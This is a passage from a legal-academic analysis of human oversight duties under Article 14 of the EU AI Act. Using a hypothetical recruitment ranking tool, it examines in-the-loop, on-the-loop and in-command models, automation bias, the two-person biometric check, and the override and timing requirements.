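The recruiter who can only watch the screen may therefore still qualify as on the loop, if their reports lead to changes in the tool. This roughly matches the narrower reading of the 2019 guidelines, under which a person on the loop can influence the system's design but only watch its operation. That role is much weaker than what Human Rights Watch or Scharre and Horowitz meant by the phrase. A person can be "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's sense and still be unable to help the applicant whose file is on the screen.

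One common form of correction also doesn't clearly fit any of the three timings. The recruiter might read yesterday's refusals, find a mistake and invite the applicant after all. This happens after the refusal has taken effect, so it isn't synchronous. But it corrects an individual case, whereas Baum and Laux describe asynchronous involvement as aimed at the system's future behaviour. It may be best to treat the appeal or second look as a separate process with a person in its loop.

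### Hard cases

If a company requires a manager to sign off every refusal, the manager is in the loop under the test even if they have never withheld a signature, because no refusal takes effect without it. Baum and Laux included the word "effectively" in their definition for this situation. How often the manager withholds a signature, and whether they read anything before signing, doesn't change their causal role, though it greatly affects whether their presence does any good. Baum and Laux are clear that a system can have a human in the loop and still lack meaningful oversight.

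If the manager's signature is optional and refusals go out after an hour with or without it, the manager is on the loop. A manager who watches closely and lets a refusal pass has no causal effect on it. Baum and Laux still think such watching serves a purpose, because the manager would have vetoed a faulty refusal.

The definition sets no minimum time for intervening. It requires only that the person intervene successfully in some possible run, so even the C-RAM operator with half a second to use a veto would seem to qualify. Yet Baum and Laux deny that a driver is "meaningfully" on the loop in real time when a car brakes in an emergency, because the braking is too fast to correct. They evidently require intervention to be practically possible, which the definition doesn't. That requirement is sensible, but it means the test is no longer purely structural, because someone has to judge how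 much time is enough.

Batches are hard to classify. Suppose the software collects the day's refusals and releases them only after an evening review. Baum and Laux class this as synchronous on-the-loop involvement with a delay, because the reviewer can still act before any refusal takes effect. That is right if the batch goes out at midnight whether or not anyone has looked at it. If the batch stays put until the reviewer presses "release", Baum and Laux's own rule about sign-offs puts the reviewer in the loop. One could also say that the reviewer is in the loop for the batch and on the loop for each refusal inside it, which they may remove or leave alone.

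Some systems need a person only for certain cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials. It handles most reports by itself and passes the ones it can't handle to a person, whom they call "on the loop". By the causal test, that person is in the loop for the reports they receive, because those produce no output without them. For the rest, they are on the loop only if they can step in. The process as a whole fits neither definition, because only some of its outputs need the person, so the two groups of reports have to be classified separately.

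Baum and Laux use a car to show how far such splitting can go. Their driver has a different role for each thing the car does:

| Function | If the driver does nothing | The driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | the destination stays as it is | in the loop |
| Changing lanes | the car stays in its lane | in the loop |
| Rerouting around traffic | the car picks a new route, which the driver could overrule | on the loop, synchronous |
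| Emergency braking | the car brakes before the driver can react | on the loop, anticipatory, if the driver can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance |

The question of whether the driver of this car is in the loop or on it has no single answer. The example also shows why more human involvement isn't always better. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose that safety-critical manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision should need a person's confirmation or be under strict human command. But a car that waited for confirmation before braking would often brake too late.

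The ranking tool raises the same difficulty at its other end, where one has to decide which output counts. If the process ends when the tool produces its list, a recruiter who reads every file is not in the loop, because the list appears without them. If it ends when an applicant receives an invitation or a refusal, the same recruiter is in the loop, because the decision has to pass through them. An employer could choose whichever description of the arrangement was more convenient.

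For most questions about harm, the natural end point is when an output takes effect on someone. The legal end point can come earlier. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law. Baum and Laux acknowledge that causal analysis helps frame the question of what legally counts as a decision but cannot settle it.

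### Where in command fits

The test does not cover human-in-command, the third model of 2019. That model describes authority over the system as a whole, while in the loop and on the loop describe a person's position relative to the chain of events that leads to an output. A personnel director who buys the ranking tool, limits it to junior posts and gives recruiters a veto has this authority, even if the director never sees an application.

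In-command oversight can therefore be combined with either of the other models. The director can require a recruiter to approve each refusal, or let refusals go out unless the recruiter objects. The director could also let the tool run with nobody in or on the loop, and would still be in command while they kept the power to withdraw it.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the three models to rising levels of risk: on the loop for low and medium risks, in the loop for medium and medium-high risks, and in command for the highest. Their example of in-command oversight is a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications. A loan officer or risk manager reviews each recommendation and approves or overrides it, so every decision has to pass through this person. The same person also "actively controls when and how AI is deployed" and can pause it on finding systematic bias. In most banks these two powers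 would belong to different people, because a loan officer who can turn down a recommendation can seldom take the model out of service. A bank that applied the ranking literally could name a senior executive as the human in command of its riskiest system and conclude that it no longer needed anyone to review individual loans.

*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, describes a similar role, "over-the-loop", in which a person has strategic oversight but "lacks granular control". The guide places this role close to on the loop, but with possibly less ability to intervene. So the power to direct a system from above is the strongest form of oversight on one list and one of the weaker forms on another, as one would expect if it doesn't belong on the same scale as the other forms.

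Being in command overlaps with being on the loop. A director who reads the monthly figures and changes the tool's limits is also on the loop, asynchronously when responding to past results and in anticipation when setting limits for future cases. But being in command also includes deciding whether to buy the tool, when there is no process to intervene in yet, and having the authority to decide what everyone else may do. A recruiter might be allowed to adjust a threshold every week but have no say in whether the company uses the tool.

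### One person in two roles

The driver in the example has several roles because the car does several things. One person can also be part of a process and be responsible for overseeing it. The recruiter who must approve each refusal may be the only person at the company who can notice that the tool has gone wrong.

Baum and Laux see no contradiction in this, but they insist that the two roles remain distinct. The recruiter is part of the process when acting as a gate, but has to judge it from outside when acting as an overseer, which Baum and Laux regard as a special kind of on-the-loop role. Doing the work keeps the recruiter engaged and familiar with the files, but it can also reduce their critical distance and expose them to conflicts of interest and automation bias. A recruiter who has approved three hundred refusals and then suspects that the tool is unfair to mothers has to question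 those approvals too, and may also be under pressure to meet a quota.

People who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are often in this position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must authorise the agent's actions, check its choices and foresee what might go wrong, all while trying to get something done. Because the agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent still needs their approval to act, so more requests would leave their causal role unchanged and probably make them worse overseers.

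The obvious remedy is to give oversight to somebody else. Where a second person at the front line is not feasible, Baum and Laux suggest dividing the work between levels of the organisation. The recruiter monitors individual cases, a colleague who approves no refusals looks for patterns across them, and another checks that the company is following the rules. They also suggest building the system to expose disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. The employer could, for example, have recruiters assess a sample of CVs before seeing the tool's scores, then show them where the two differ. Baum and Laux do not expect either measure to remove the conflict entirely.

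A person outside the decision chain does not necessarily judge independently of the system. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises a warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the doctor can overrule its priorities or change its thresholds, so the doctor is clearly on the loop. But after long use, the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions, even when the doctor overrules it. A judge who reads a risk score before deciding on parole is in the loop, yet may weigh the score against legal reasoning and knowledge of the case that do not come from the software. Baum and Laux tell the two cases apart by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. The answer is a matter of degree, and it does not follow from the person's place in the causal chain.

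## The duties to understand, monitor and interpret, and the two-person check

Two of the five abilities in Article 14(4), overriding an output and interrupting the system, require the overseer to act on the machine. The other three mainly concern what the overseer knows, so a recruiter who can only watch refusals go out can mostly meet them. However, point (a) also refers to "addressing" anomalies, which requires more than knowledge. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) rules out merely watching.

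### Understanding and monitoring

Point (a) covers understanding the system and monitoring its operation. In the European Commission's published text, the monitoring includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

The need to understand the system is the same under all three models. If the tool misreads CVs set in two columns, the recruiter who approves each refusal, the recruiter who monitors the tool and the director who decides whether to buy it all need to know. The software house should already have much of this information. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the technical documentation the Act requires includes the system's expected accuracy, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. But this documentation doesn't help a recruiter until someone turns it into instructions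 or a display that the recruiter can use.

Monitoring presupposes a system that runs while somebody watches it, so it suits a person on the loop, in the supervisory sense, better than a person in the loop. A recruiter who approves refusals one by one sees one application at a time, and each refusal of a parent who took time off may look defensible by itself. The fault only shows across dozens of files. A provider that makes every refusal wait for approval, but shows the recruiter only the current file, has therefore not done enough under point (a). It would also need to show how the tool's results develop over time.

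It is unclear whether a person who only watches can meet the requirement of "addressing" anomalies. On a narrow reading, they can, because "in view of" introduces the purpose of monitoring, and the text does not specify that whoever detects a fault must also correct it. For example, if the recruiter notices that the tool has begun to refuse everyone from one university and phones the software house, which repairs it, somebody has addressed the anomaly as a result of the recruiter's monitoring. On a stricter reading, the overseer must be able to address the anomaly personally, because paragraph 4 lists only things that overseers themselves must be able to do.

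Even on the narrow reading, monitoring must be able to lead to action. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. A "mere observer" lacks causal power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or actions that the workplace ignores. A fault-reporting address that nobody reads would be another pseudo-option.

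The observer's knowledge is also incomplete. Sterz and colleagues include in this knowledge an awareness of which interventions are available and what each would do. A recruiter without controls lacks this awareness because they have no interventions to use.

How much causal power the overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot working beside a person might need a stop button or manual control. For a tool that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee, it might be enough for the overseer to be able to overwrite or disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. This example resembles the ranking tool, except that a committee still makes the decision. If the software sends the refusals itself, reporting a problem to the provider may help later applicants but not those already refused.

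Point (a) alone probably requires only that the person watching can get the system corrected quickly enough for the harm at stake, even if someone else makes the correction. A recruiter who can only watch could meet that requirement if the employer acts promptly on their reports. If nobody acts on the reports, the recruiter can detect anomalies but they are not addressed. Whether the recruiter must also be able to block a particular refusal depends on point (d).

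### Awareness of automation bias

Point (b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. It applies "in particular" to systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of someone in the loop, like the recruiter who consults the ranking and then chooses whom to invite.

The words "in particular" do not exclude anyone else. A recruiter who monitors automatic refusals can also trust the tool too much, by assuming it works and no longer looking closely. Automation bias produces too many approvals in the loop and too few interventions on the loop. The missing interventions are harder to notice, because a recruiter who has stopped paying attention does not intervene, and neither does one who has checked everything and found no fault.

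A recruiter who can only watch the tool could comply fully with point (b). They could be aware that they tend to trust it, and even manage to distrust it, without affecting any applicant.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only bias the AI Act names, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The fullest discussion they quote is from a European Parliament opinion, which warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The Act defines automation bias in a single phrase, which they find workable for lawyers but much simpler than what psychologists have learned over decades. That leaves open who must address the bias, what they must do, and how anyone could prove that they had failed.

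Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but automation bias arises where the deployer uses the system, and the provider controls only some of its causes. In recruitment, for example, the software house designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the employer decides how many files each recruiter handles, how much training they get and whether they have to answer for their decisions. A tired recruiter with four hundred applications and a noon deadline may well rely on the ranking whatever the manual advises. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes. They base this on Article 26(2), which doesn't mention automation bias but requires "necessary" training and support. In their view, what is necessary depends on what is expected of an overseer under Article 14. They present this as a plausible interpretation, not as settled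 law.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a duty to notify, and do no more than add a paragraph to the manual explaining that automation bias exists. They reject this reading because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings make anyone more aware cannot know whether they have any effect. The word "remain" in point (b) supports their view, since a notice read on the first day is unlikely to keep a recruiter alert in the third month.

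Better measures exist, at least in theory. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow some from American proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in the courts: on-screen reminders that people can be wrong, a slower pace of work, and a record of decisions that might reveal a pattern. A software company could build all of these into a ranking tool.

It is less clear that anyone has to reduce the bias itself, rather than just make people aware of it. Halving a recruiter's workload might make them less biased without making them more aware of the bias, so point (b) does not literally cover it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 should nevertheless require measures that work. They argue that if awareness alone turns out to be insufficient, the general requirement of effective oversight obliges both providers and deployers to take proportionate measures based on current research. That requirement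 seems a better basis for a duty to prevent bias than point (b), which is worded in terms of awareness and would have to be stretched a long way to include one.

A provider can also warn users too often. If the tool keeps telling recruiters not to trust it, they may start to reject correct rankings, which would harm applicants too. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person, even when the algorithm is more accurate. The Act does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that hand power to machines, though they also think the law would have been better if it had addressed cognitive biases generally.

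Providers can face substantial fines for breaching their duties, but proving a breach is perhaps the biggest problem, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval proves little, since the recruiter may have had good reasons to agree with the tool. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and repeating a company's recruitment round as an experiment for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions. Such an expert could check what the recruiters had been told about automation bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. Four hundred approvals in one morning with no files opened would be strong evidence of inattention.

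The same two authors want the harmonised standards for the Act to refer to the state of research on how people work with AI. Providers would then have to keep up with the evidence, and the standards could cover biases that the Act leaves out.

Complying with point (b) does not establish that a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier read the *SCHUFA* judgment to mean that the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the machine's decision. That can be so even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. An employer's refusals could therefore count as automated decisions even if it had taught its recruiters about automation bias.

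### Interpreting the output

Point (c), on interpreting the output correctly, mentions interpretation tools but not decisions or monitoring, and it fits all three models equally well. Its practical requirements depend on what the person is looking at.

To correctly interpret a score of 61 next to an applicant's name, a recruiter needs to know what the number measures. It might be a prediction of how well the applicant would do the job, or only a measure of how closely the CV matches the wording of the advertisement. The recruiter also needs to know whether 61 differs meaningfully from 64, and whether the scoring system has lowered the score because of something irrelevant, such as a missing date. A helpful interpretation tool would show which parts of the CV raised or lowered the score.

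A recruiter who monitors thousands of applications on a dashboard cannot read scores in this way. They see rates, averages and alerts, and have to judge whether a difference between groups indicates a fault. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example by the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues in which ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three of the women and four of the men for interview. The women's selection rate of 0.30 is 75 per cent of the men's rate of 0.40, so the system does not meet the provider's fairness threshold if that threshold is 80 per cent.

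With twenty applicants, though, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. If the system had selected 3,000 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation. A dashboard that displayed only "75 per cent" would be equally alarming in both cases, so the provider would at least have to show the numbers behind the percentage to make correct interpretation possible. The recruiter reviewing one file at a time would see none of these figures and could interpret every score correctly without noticing the difference between the rates for women and men.

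Even with good figures, the correct interpretation may be unclear. The overseer in the example might look at the selected candidates and conclude that the process was fair after all. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's 80 per cent threshold would not bind the overseer, who should consider EU non-discrimination law instead. So far, that law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The provider can therefore explain what a number means but cannot decide for the recruiter whether it amounts to discrimination.

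A person who only monitors the system can fully meet point (c), because interpreting an output correctly requires information, not controls. Someone who monitors all the outputs may have more of that information than a colleague who approves files one at a time.

### Two people before any action

Unlike the three duties above, Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which the European Commission's draft guidelines define by three conditions. The system must be meant to establish who someone is, it must do so without the person's active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with a reference database. A system that searches a stadium's camera recordings after an incident, to identify the offenders from a database, meets these conditions. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo doesn't, because it only verifies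 a claimed identity.

Suppose a football club runs such a search after a fight in the stands, and data protection law allows it. If the system names a supporter, the club cannot ban them on the basis of that identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

Under Baum and Laux's test, both people are in the loop only if the process ends with the ban rather than the match. The club cannot ban the supporter without their contribution, but the system can produce matches without anyone's approval. Article 14(5) fixes the end point at the club's action, while the rest of the article leaves it open. An employee who only watches matches appear while the club's software sends out bans does not meet the requirement. A veto would not be enough either, because a ban would still go out whenever the employee did nothing.

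*Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the check on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for people. The two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. It may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, and the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether the second person may know the first one's answer. If they may, and the first is a senior colleague, the second might defer to that answer instead of verifying the match separately.

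In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person requirement lapses only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies this exception by the "specificities" of these areas but does not explain what they are. Speed is one possible reason, for instance when police are searching for a moving suspect. But in these areas a wrong match can also lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would do the most harm.

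Where the exception applies, the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26(10) also bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a "post-remote" system, one that searches material recorded earlier. The European Commission describes this limit as additional to Article 14 and, as an example of the further analysis it has in mind, suggests checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. In practice, the limit requires a step between the match and the decision, but unlike the two-person check, it does not require two people. It covers only law enforcement authorities and only decisions with adverse legal effects.

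### Does one express gate rule out others?

Article 14(5) is the only provision in the article that expressly requires a person's approval before any action is taken. Lawyers often argue from such contrasts. Here the argument would be that the legislators required prior approval for one kind of system and so did not mean to require it for the others. By this reasoning, an employer may let its ranking tool send refusals automatically as long as a recruiter can intervene.

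The drafting history supports the argument. The Commission's White Paper listed prior human validation as a general option, but the Commission then proposed to require it only for biometric identification. Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also supports the argument by calling the two-person check an "enhanced" oversight requirement. The check would add much less if every high-risk system already needed a person to approve each output.

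The words "in addition" count against this. The two-person check comes on top of the oversight measures in paragraph 3, which must be commensurate with each system's risks. Paragraph 5 does not limit what those measures may have to include. Suppose a system can stop a family's welfare payments the same day, and a later correction comes too late to pay the rent. A provider could hardly claim that a veto was commensurate if no overseer could realistically use it in time. Requiring a person to confirm the decision before it takes effect might be the only commensurate measure.

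Paragraph 5 may add the second person and the separate verification rather than the gate itself, so the phrase "in addition" need not imply that the ordinary measures contain no gate. It also adds certainty, because a provider can argue under paragraphs 3 and 4 about what is commensurate, appropriate and proportionate, but paragraph 5 leaves no such room outside its exception, even where the stakes are low. For example, the European Commission's draft guidelines class software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive as remote biometric identification. Read literally, Article 14(5) would require two people to confirm a politician's face before the broadcaster did anything with the match. An express rule for one kind of system therefore still has a purpose if other systems sometimes need a gate too, because it removes the provider's discretion.

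The argument from the express gate therefore refutes the claim that Article 14 always requires a person in the loop. It does not establish that a person on the loop is always enough, since that depends on the particular system's risks. Nor does it support monitoring without the power to intervene, because it does not distinguish between a recruiter who can intervene and one who cannot, as neither has a gate.

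Article 14(5) also fits poorly with Baum and Laux's claim that an overseer, as an overseer, is never a necessary link in the decision chain. The recital describes two people who are necessary links and calls their task human oversight. This is not an error by Baum and Laux, who do not set out to define the Act's terms, but it means that "oversight" in the Act can include being in the loop.

The table compares these duties with the three models, using "in the loop" in its strict sense and "on the loop" in its supervisory sense.

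| Duty | In the loop | On the loop | In command | Could a person who only watches meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system | needed to judge each case | needed to know when to step in | needed to decide whether to use the system | yes |
| (a) monitor and detect anomalies | possible, but patterns are hard to see one case at a time | closest fit | possible through reports and overall figures | yes |
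| (a) address anomalies | by withholding approval or reporting the fault | by intervening or having the system corrected | by changing or withdrawing the system | only if someone else acts on their reports in time |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | chiefly in view | also covered | not singled out | yes, but without effect on the output |
| (c) interpret outputs correctly | usually one case | usually many cases at once | usually long-term results | yes |
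| 14(5) confirm a biometric match | required, with two people | not enough | not enough | no |

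## Whether a person who monitors can meet the duty to override

A recruiter who can only watch the system will find point (d) of Article 14(4) harder to meet than the duties to understand, monitor and interpret. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", against using the system, or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. All of these require the overseer to change what happens. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, therefore reads Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to override, not merely one who is present. That reading is probably right, but the wording gives providers several ways to argue that the Article requires less. A recruiter may also have an override button but not enough time to use it.

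### Four verbs

The four verbs in point (d) fit different kinds of oversight.

*Not using* the system is closest to human-in-command, though it is a much smaller decision than whether to buy the tool. A recruiter might notice that an applicant has sent a portfolio instead of a CV, take the application out of the tool's queue and read it themselves. To do that, they need a way to remove the application before the tool processes it.

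A person can *disregard* an output only if they make the decision after the tool has produced it, so disregarding fits human-in-the-loop oversight. A recruiter who chooses whom to invite can ignore a low score. If the tool sends the refusals itself, they go out even if the recruiter ignores the score.

*Overriding* means replacing or blocking a particular output. The term best describes what a person on the loop, in the supervisory sense, does when they act before the output takes effect. A person in the loop can also override, by inviting someone the tool recommended refusing, but this is hardly different from disregarding the output.

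*Reversing* happens after the output has taken effect, as when the recruiter invites an applicant whom the tool rejected the day before. This is also a job for someone on the loop.

The phrase "in any particular situation" ties all four to individual cases. A recruiter lacks the ability that point (d) describes if they can only ask for next month's version to treat parents better, or if their override button works only for problems the provider foresaw, such as unreadable files. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. Its questions on point (d) include whether overseers can override outputs outside predefined cases, and whether they can override or reverse an output in time after an alert.

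AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, explains point (d) in a non-binding guide as a matter of autonomy, including the ability to "prevail over a decision made by the system". Most of its explanation follows the 2019 definition of human-in-command almost word for word, but it lists its recommended measures for point (d) under the heading "Governance Human in/on the loop". Including on-the-loop oversight is consistent with AESIA's reading of the ambiguous 2019 definition of that term, which it paraphrases as an ability to intervene during the system's life cycle "and in the monitoring of its operation", so the person monitoring the system can also intervene.

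### Why watching alone is not enough

The case against a recruiter who only watches has three premises:

1. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able to take the decisions in point (d).
2. To be able to take them, an overseer needs a control that works, and either enough time before the output takes effect or an effect that someone can undo.
3. A person who only watches has no such control.

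It follows that a system which only lets its overseers watch does not comply with point (d).

An override has to change the outcome. A very literal provider might object to the second premise that the overseer only has to be able to *decide*, which the recruiter could do by watching a refusal go out and deciding that it was wrong. But if the refusal stays in place, the recruiter has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Recital 73 also calls, where appropriate, for a system that is "responsive to the human operator", which this one would not be.

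A better objection is that the control doesn't have to be in the software. Article 14(3) allows measures that the deployer carries out, so a recruiter without an override button might phone the IT department to have a refusal blocked. If the department answers and must comply, the recruiter has a control and is no longer only monitoring. The third premise still holds, but it covers fewer people than one would assume from their screens alone.

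Some people who appear to have controls can also, in practice, only monitor. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a Polish example, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged overrides or even prohibited them, and where overrides were prohibited, advisers could in practice only monitor.

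### Whether reversal is enough

A provider could accept all three premises and still send every refusal immediately, as long as recruiters can reverse it later, because point (d) lists reversal as one of several options joined by "or".

The grammar counts against this reading. If a shop tells customers they may pay by cash or card, the choice is theirs and the shop cannot refuse cards. Point (d) likewise lists things that the *overseer* must be able to decide to do. When the drafters wanted to give the provider a choice, they said so, as in Article 14(3), which allows "either one or both" types of measure. Letting every mistake take effect first also fits poorly with the aim of oversight in Article 14(2), which is to "prevent or minimise" risks. Recital 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes overseers intervening "in order to avoid negative consequences or risks".

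Still, the provider cannot offer options that make no sense for its system. In one of AESIA's examples, a faulty sensor causes a smart insulin pump to propose the wrong dose. Once the patient has taken the dose, nobody can reverse it, although a doctor may be able to treat the effects. The sensible reading is that overseers must have whichever of the options the system allows, and that reversal is enough by itself only if it undoes the harm.

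Reversing a decision after it takes effect sometimes prevents most of the harm. An applicant who receives a refusal on Monday and an invitation with an apology on Tuesday has lost very little. If the employer filled the last interview slot on Monday evening, a correction on Tuesday helps the applicant much less. The EDPS mentions people whom the police arrest or search because a system misidentified them, then release after a person has checked. Releasing them stops the harm but does not undo the arrest or search.

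*Article 7* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is stricter about what counts as reversible. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. It may not regard outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. If the same rule applied to Article 14, reversal would almost never be enough, because oversight is supposed to prevent those same harms.

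Article 7 lists the possibility of a human override and the reversibility of the outcome as separate criteria, which gives some support to the view that one is not a substitute for the other. It does not show that reversing an output never works as a remedy. Its criteria are for judging kinds of use, not individual mistakes, and the legislators would hardly have included "reverse" in Article 14(4)(d) if they had thought it never worked.

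### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The provider's best argument is probably that the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues, who worked from an almost identical text shortly before the Act was adopted, conclude that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, and that even which requirements apply depends heavily on the individual case. If they are right, a provider could sometimes leave out the override.

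*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) ties the phrase to the findings of the risk management process, which the Act requires for every high-risk system. This makes the exception harder to abuse, because a provider that leaves out an override would have to show from its own risk analysis that overseers do not need one or that it would do more harm than good. Arguing that overrides slow the product down would presumably not be enough.

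Suppose software closes a gas valve a tenth of a second after it detects a leak. No operator can override that in time, and waiting for one would be dangerous, so requiring an override before the valve closes would be inappropriate. Even with this exception, the operator could reopen the valve after a false alarm, or take the software out of service while engineers work on the pipe.

A delay would probably take away little of the ranking tool's usefulness. The employer loses almost nothing by holding each refusal for a day, and few applicants are worse off for hearing a day later.

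The exception is also limited because it belongs to paragraph 4, which implements paragraphs 1 to 3. Paragraph 1 requires, without any such qualification, that people can effectively oversee the system, and Sterz and colleagues treat this as a minimum threshold. A provider can adapt or omit individual abilities, but the remaining ones must still allow an overseer to reduce the risks. Without any of the options in point (d), the recruiter could only report faults, unless they could stop the whole tool.

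Point (d) is harder to meet for AI agents than for the ranking tool. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a framework of control that is difficult to establish for agents in practice. A recruitment agent might score a CV, write to the applicant and change the interview calendar in a single run, so a recruiter who disagrees with the score would also have to correct the message and the calendar. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that Article 14 requires the form of oversight for agents to be determined case by case, and that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents at runtime can make that determination.

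However, difficulty does not obviously excuse the provider. The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) apply only to measures that the provider builds into the system. A provider that can't build in an override can still look for a measure that the deployer can carry out. For instance, it could instruct employers not to connect the agent to their email, so that a recruiter has to send the letters.

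### Whether anyone has to use the override

Suppose the ranking tool holds every refusal for a day and has a clearly marked button for blocking one, but no recruiter presses it all year. The software house has still met its duty under paragraph 4, because that duty is to *enable* people to override the tool, and it can't make the employer's staff do so.

Article 14(1) also concerns what is possible, because it requires that systems "can be effectively overseen". "Effectively" means that the possibility must be realistic. If the override button were buried under several menus and took ten minutes to find, recruiters could override in theory, but a competent recruiter with an ordinary workload would rarely manage it. The provider therefore meets its duty if people in the overseer's position realistically could act, even if nobody ever does.

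Baum and Laux's definition of a human overseer comes close to this standard. Their overseer is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously, and to intervene if necessary, to "substantially reduce" the risks. They admit that it is hard to establish how much reduction is enough.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two main ways to check whether a system meets such a standard. One is a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have had training. The other is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

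A checklist is cheap, but the buried button might pass it. An experiment would expose the problem, but it would be expensive and its results might not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if a company is allowed to argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

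A test with planted mistakes seems necessary for the override. AESIA already recommends building a "forced error mode" into systems to check whether their users trust them too much. The software house could use the same feature to test whether recruiters can block a bad refusal before it goes out.

Even if a button passes such a test, an employer can prevent staff from using it. If the Polish system had been a high-risk system under the Act, the managers' ban on overrides would have conflicted with Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have authority. The provider would have been responsible under Article 14 for the confusing presentation of results, but identifying who was at fault for either problem would not have helped a job seeker placed in the wrong category.

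### The time available

A recruiter with a working button also needs enough time to use it. If the clock starts when the system produces an output, the overseer can override it only if:

*detection time + decision time + action time < time until the output takes effect*

Detection time lasts until the overseer notices that something may be wrong with a particular output, including any time the output spends unread in a queue. Decision time is how long the overseer then needs to decide what to do. Action time is how long it takes to block or replace the output, including any phone calls.

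Suppose the tool sends each refusal after ten minutes. A recruiter notices an odd refusal after six minutes, spends three minutes checking the file and blocks the refusal immediately. If the recruiter instead had to call the IT department and the call took five minutes, the total would be fourteen minutes and the tool would already have sent the refusal. The recruiter was equally attentive in both cases. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has only a split second to overwrite an output may be unable to press the button. Experiments are needed to determine how long people take to notice a fault and react.

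A person in the loop has no such deadline. A slow recruiter makes applicants wait longer but doesn't let a wrong refusal through.

If the effect is reversible, the deadline is later. The same three times must add up to less than the time until reversal no longer helps, which might be when the interview slots are full or the applicant has accepted another job.

The time reviewers have to override also depends on which effect they need to prevent, since under the *SCHUFA* judgment a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If a bank holds its refusal letters for a day but passes the underlying score to another lender immediately, its reviewers have a day to stop the letter but no time to stop the score.

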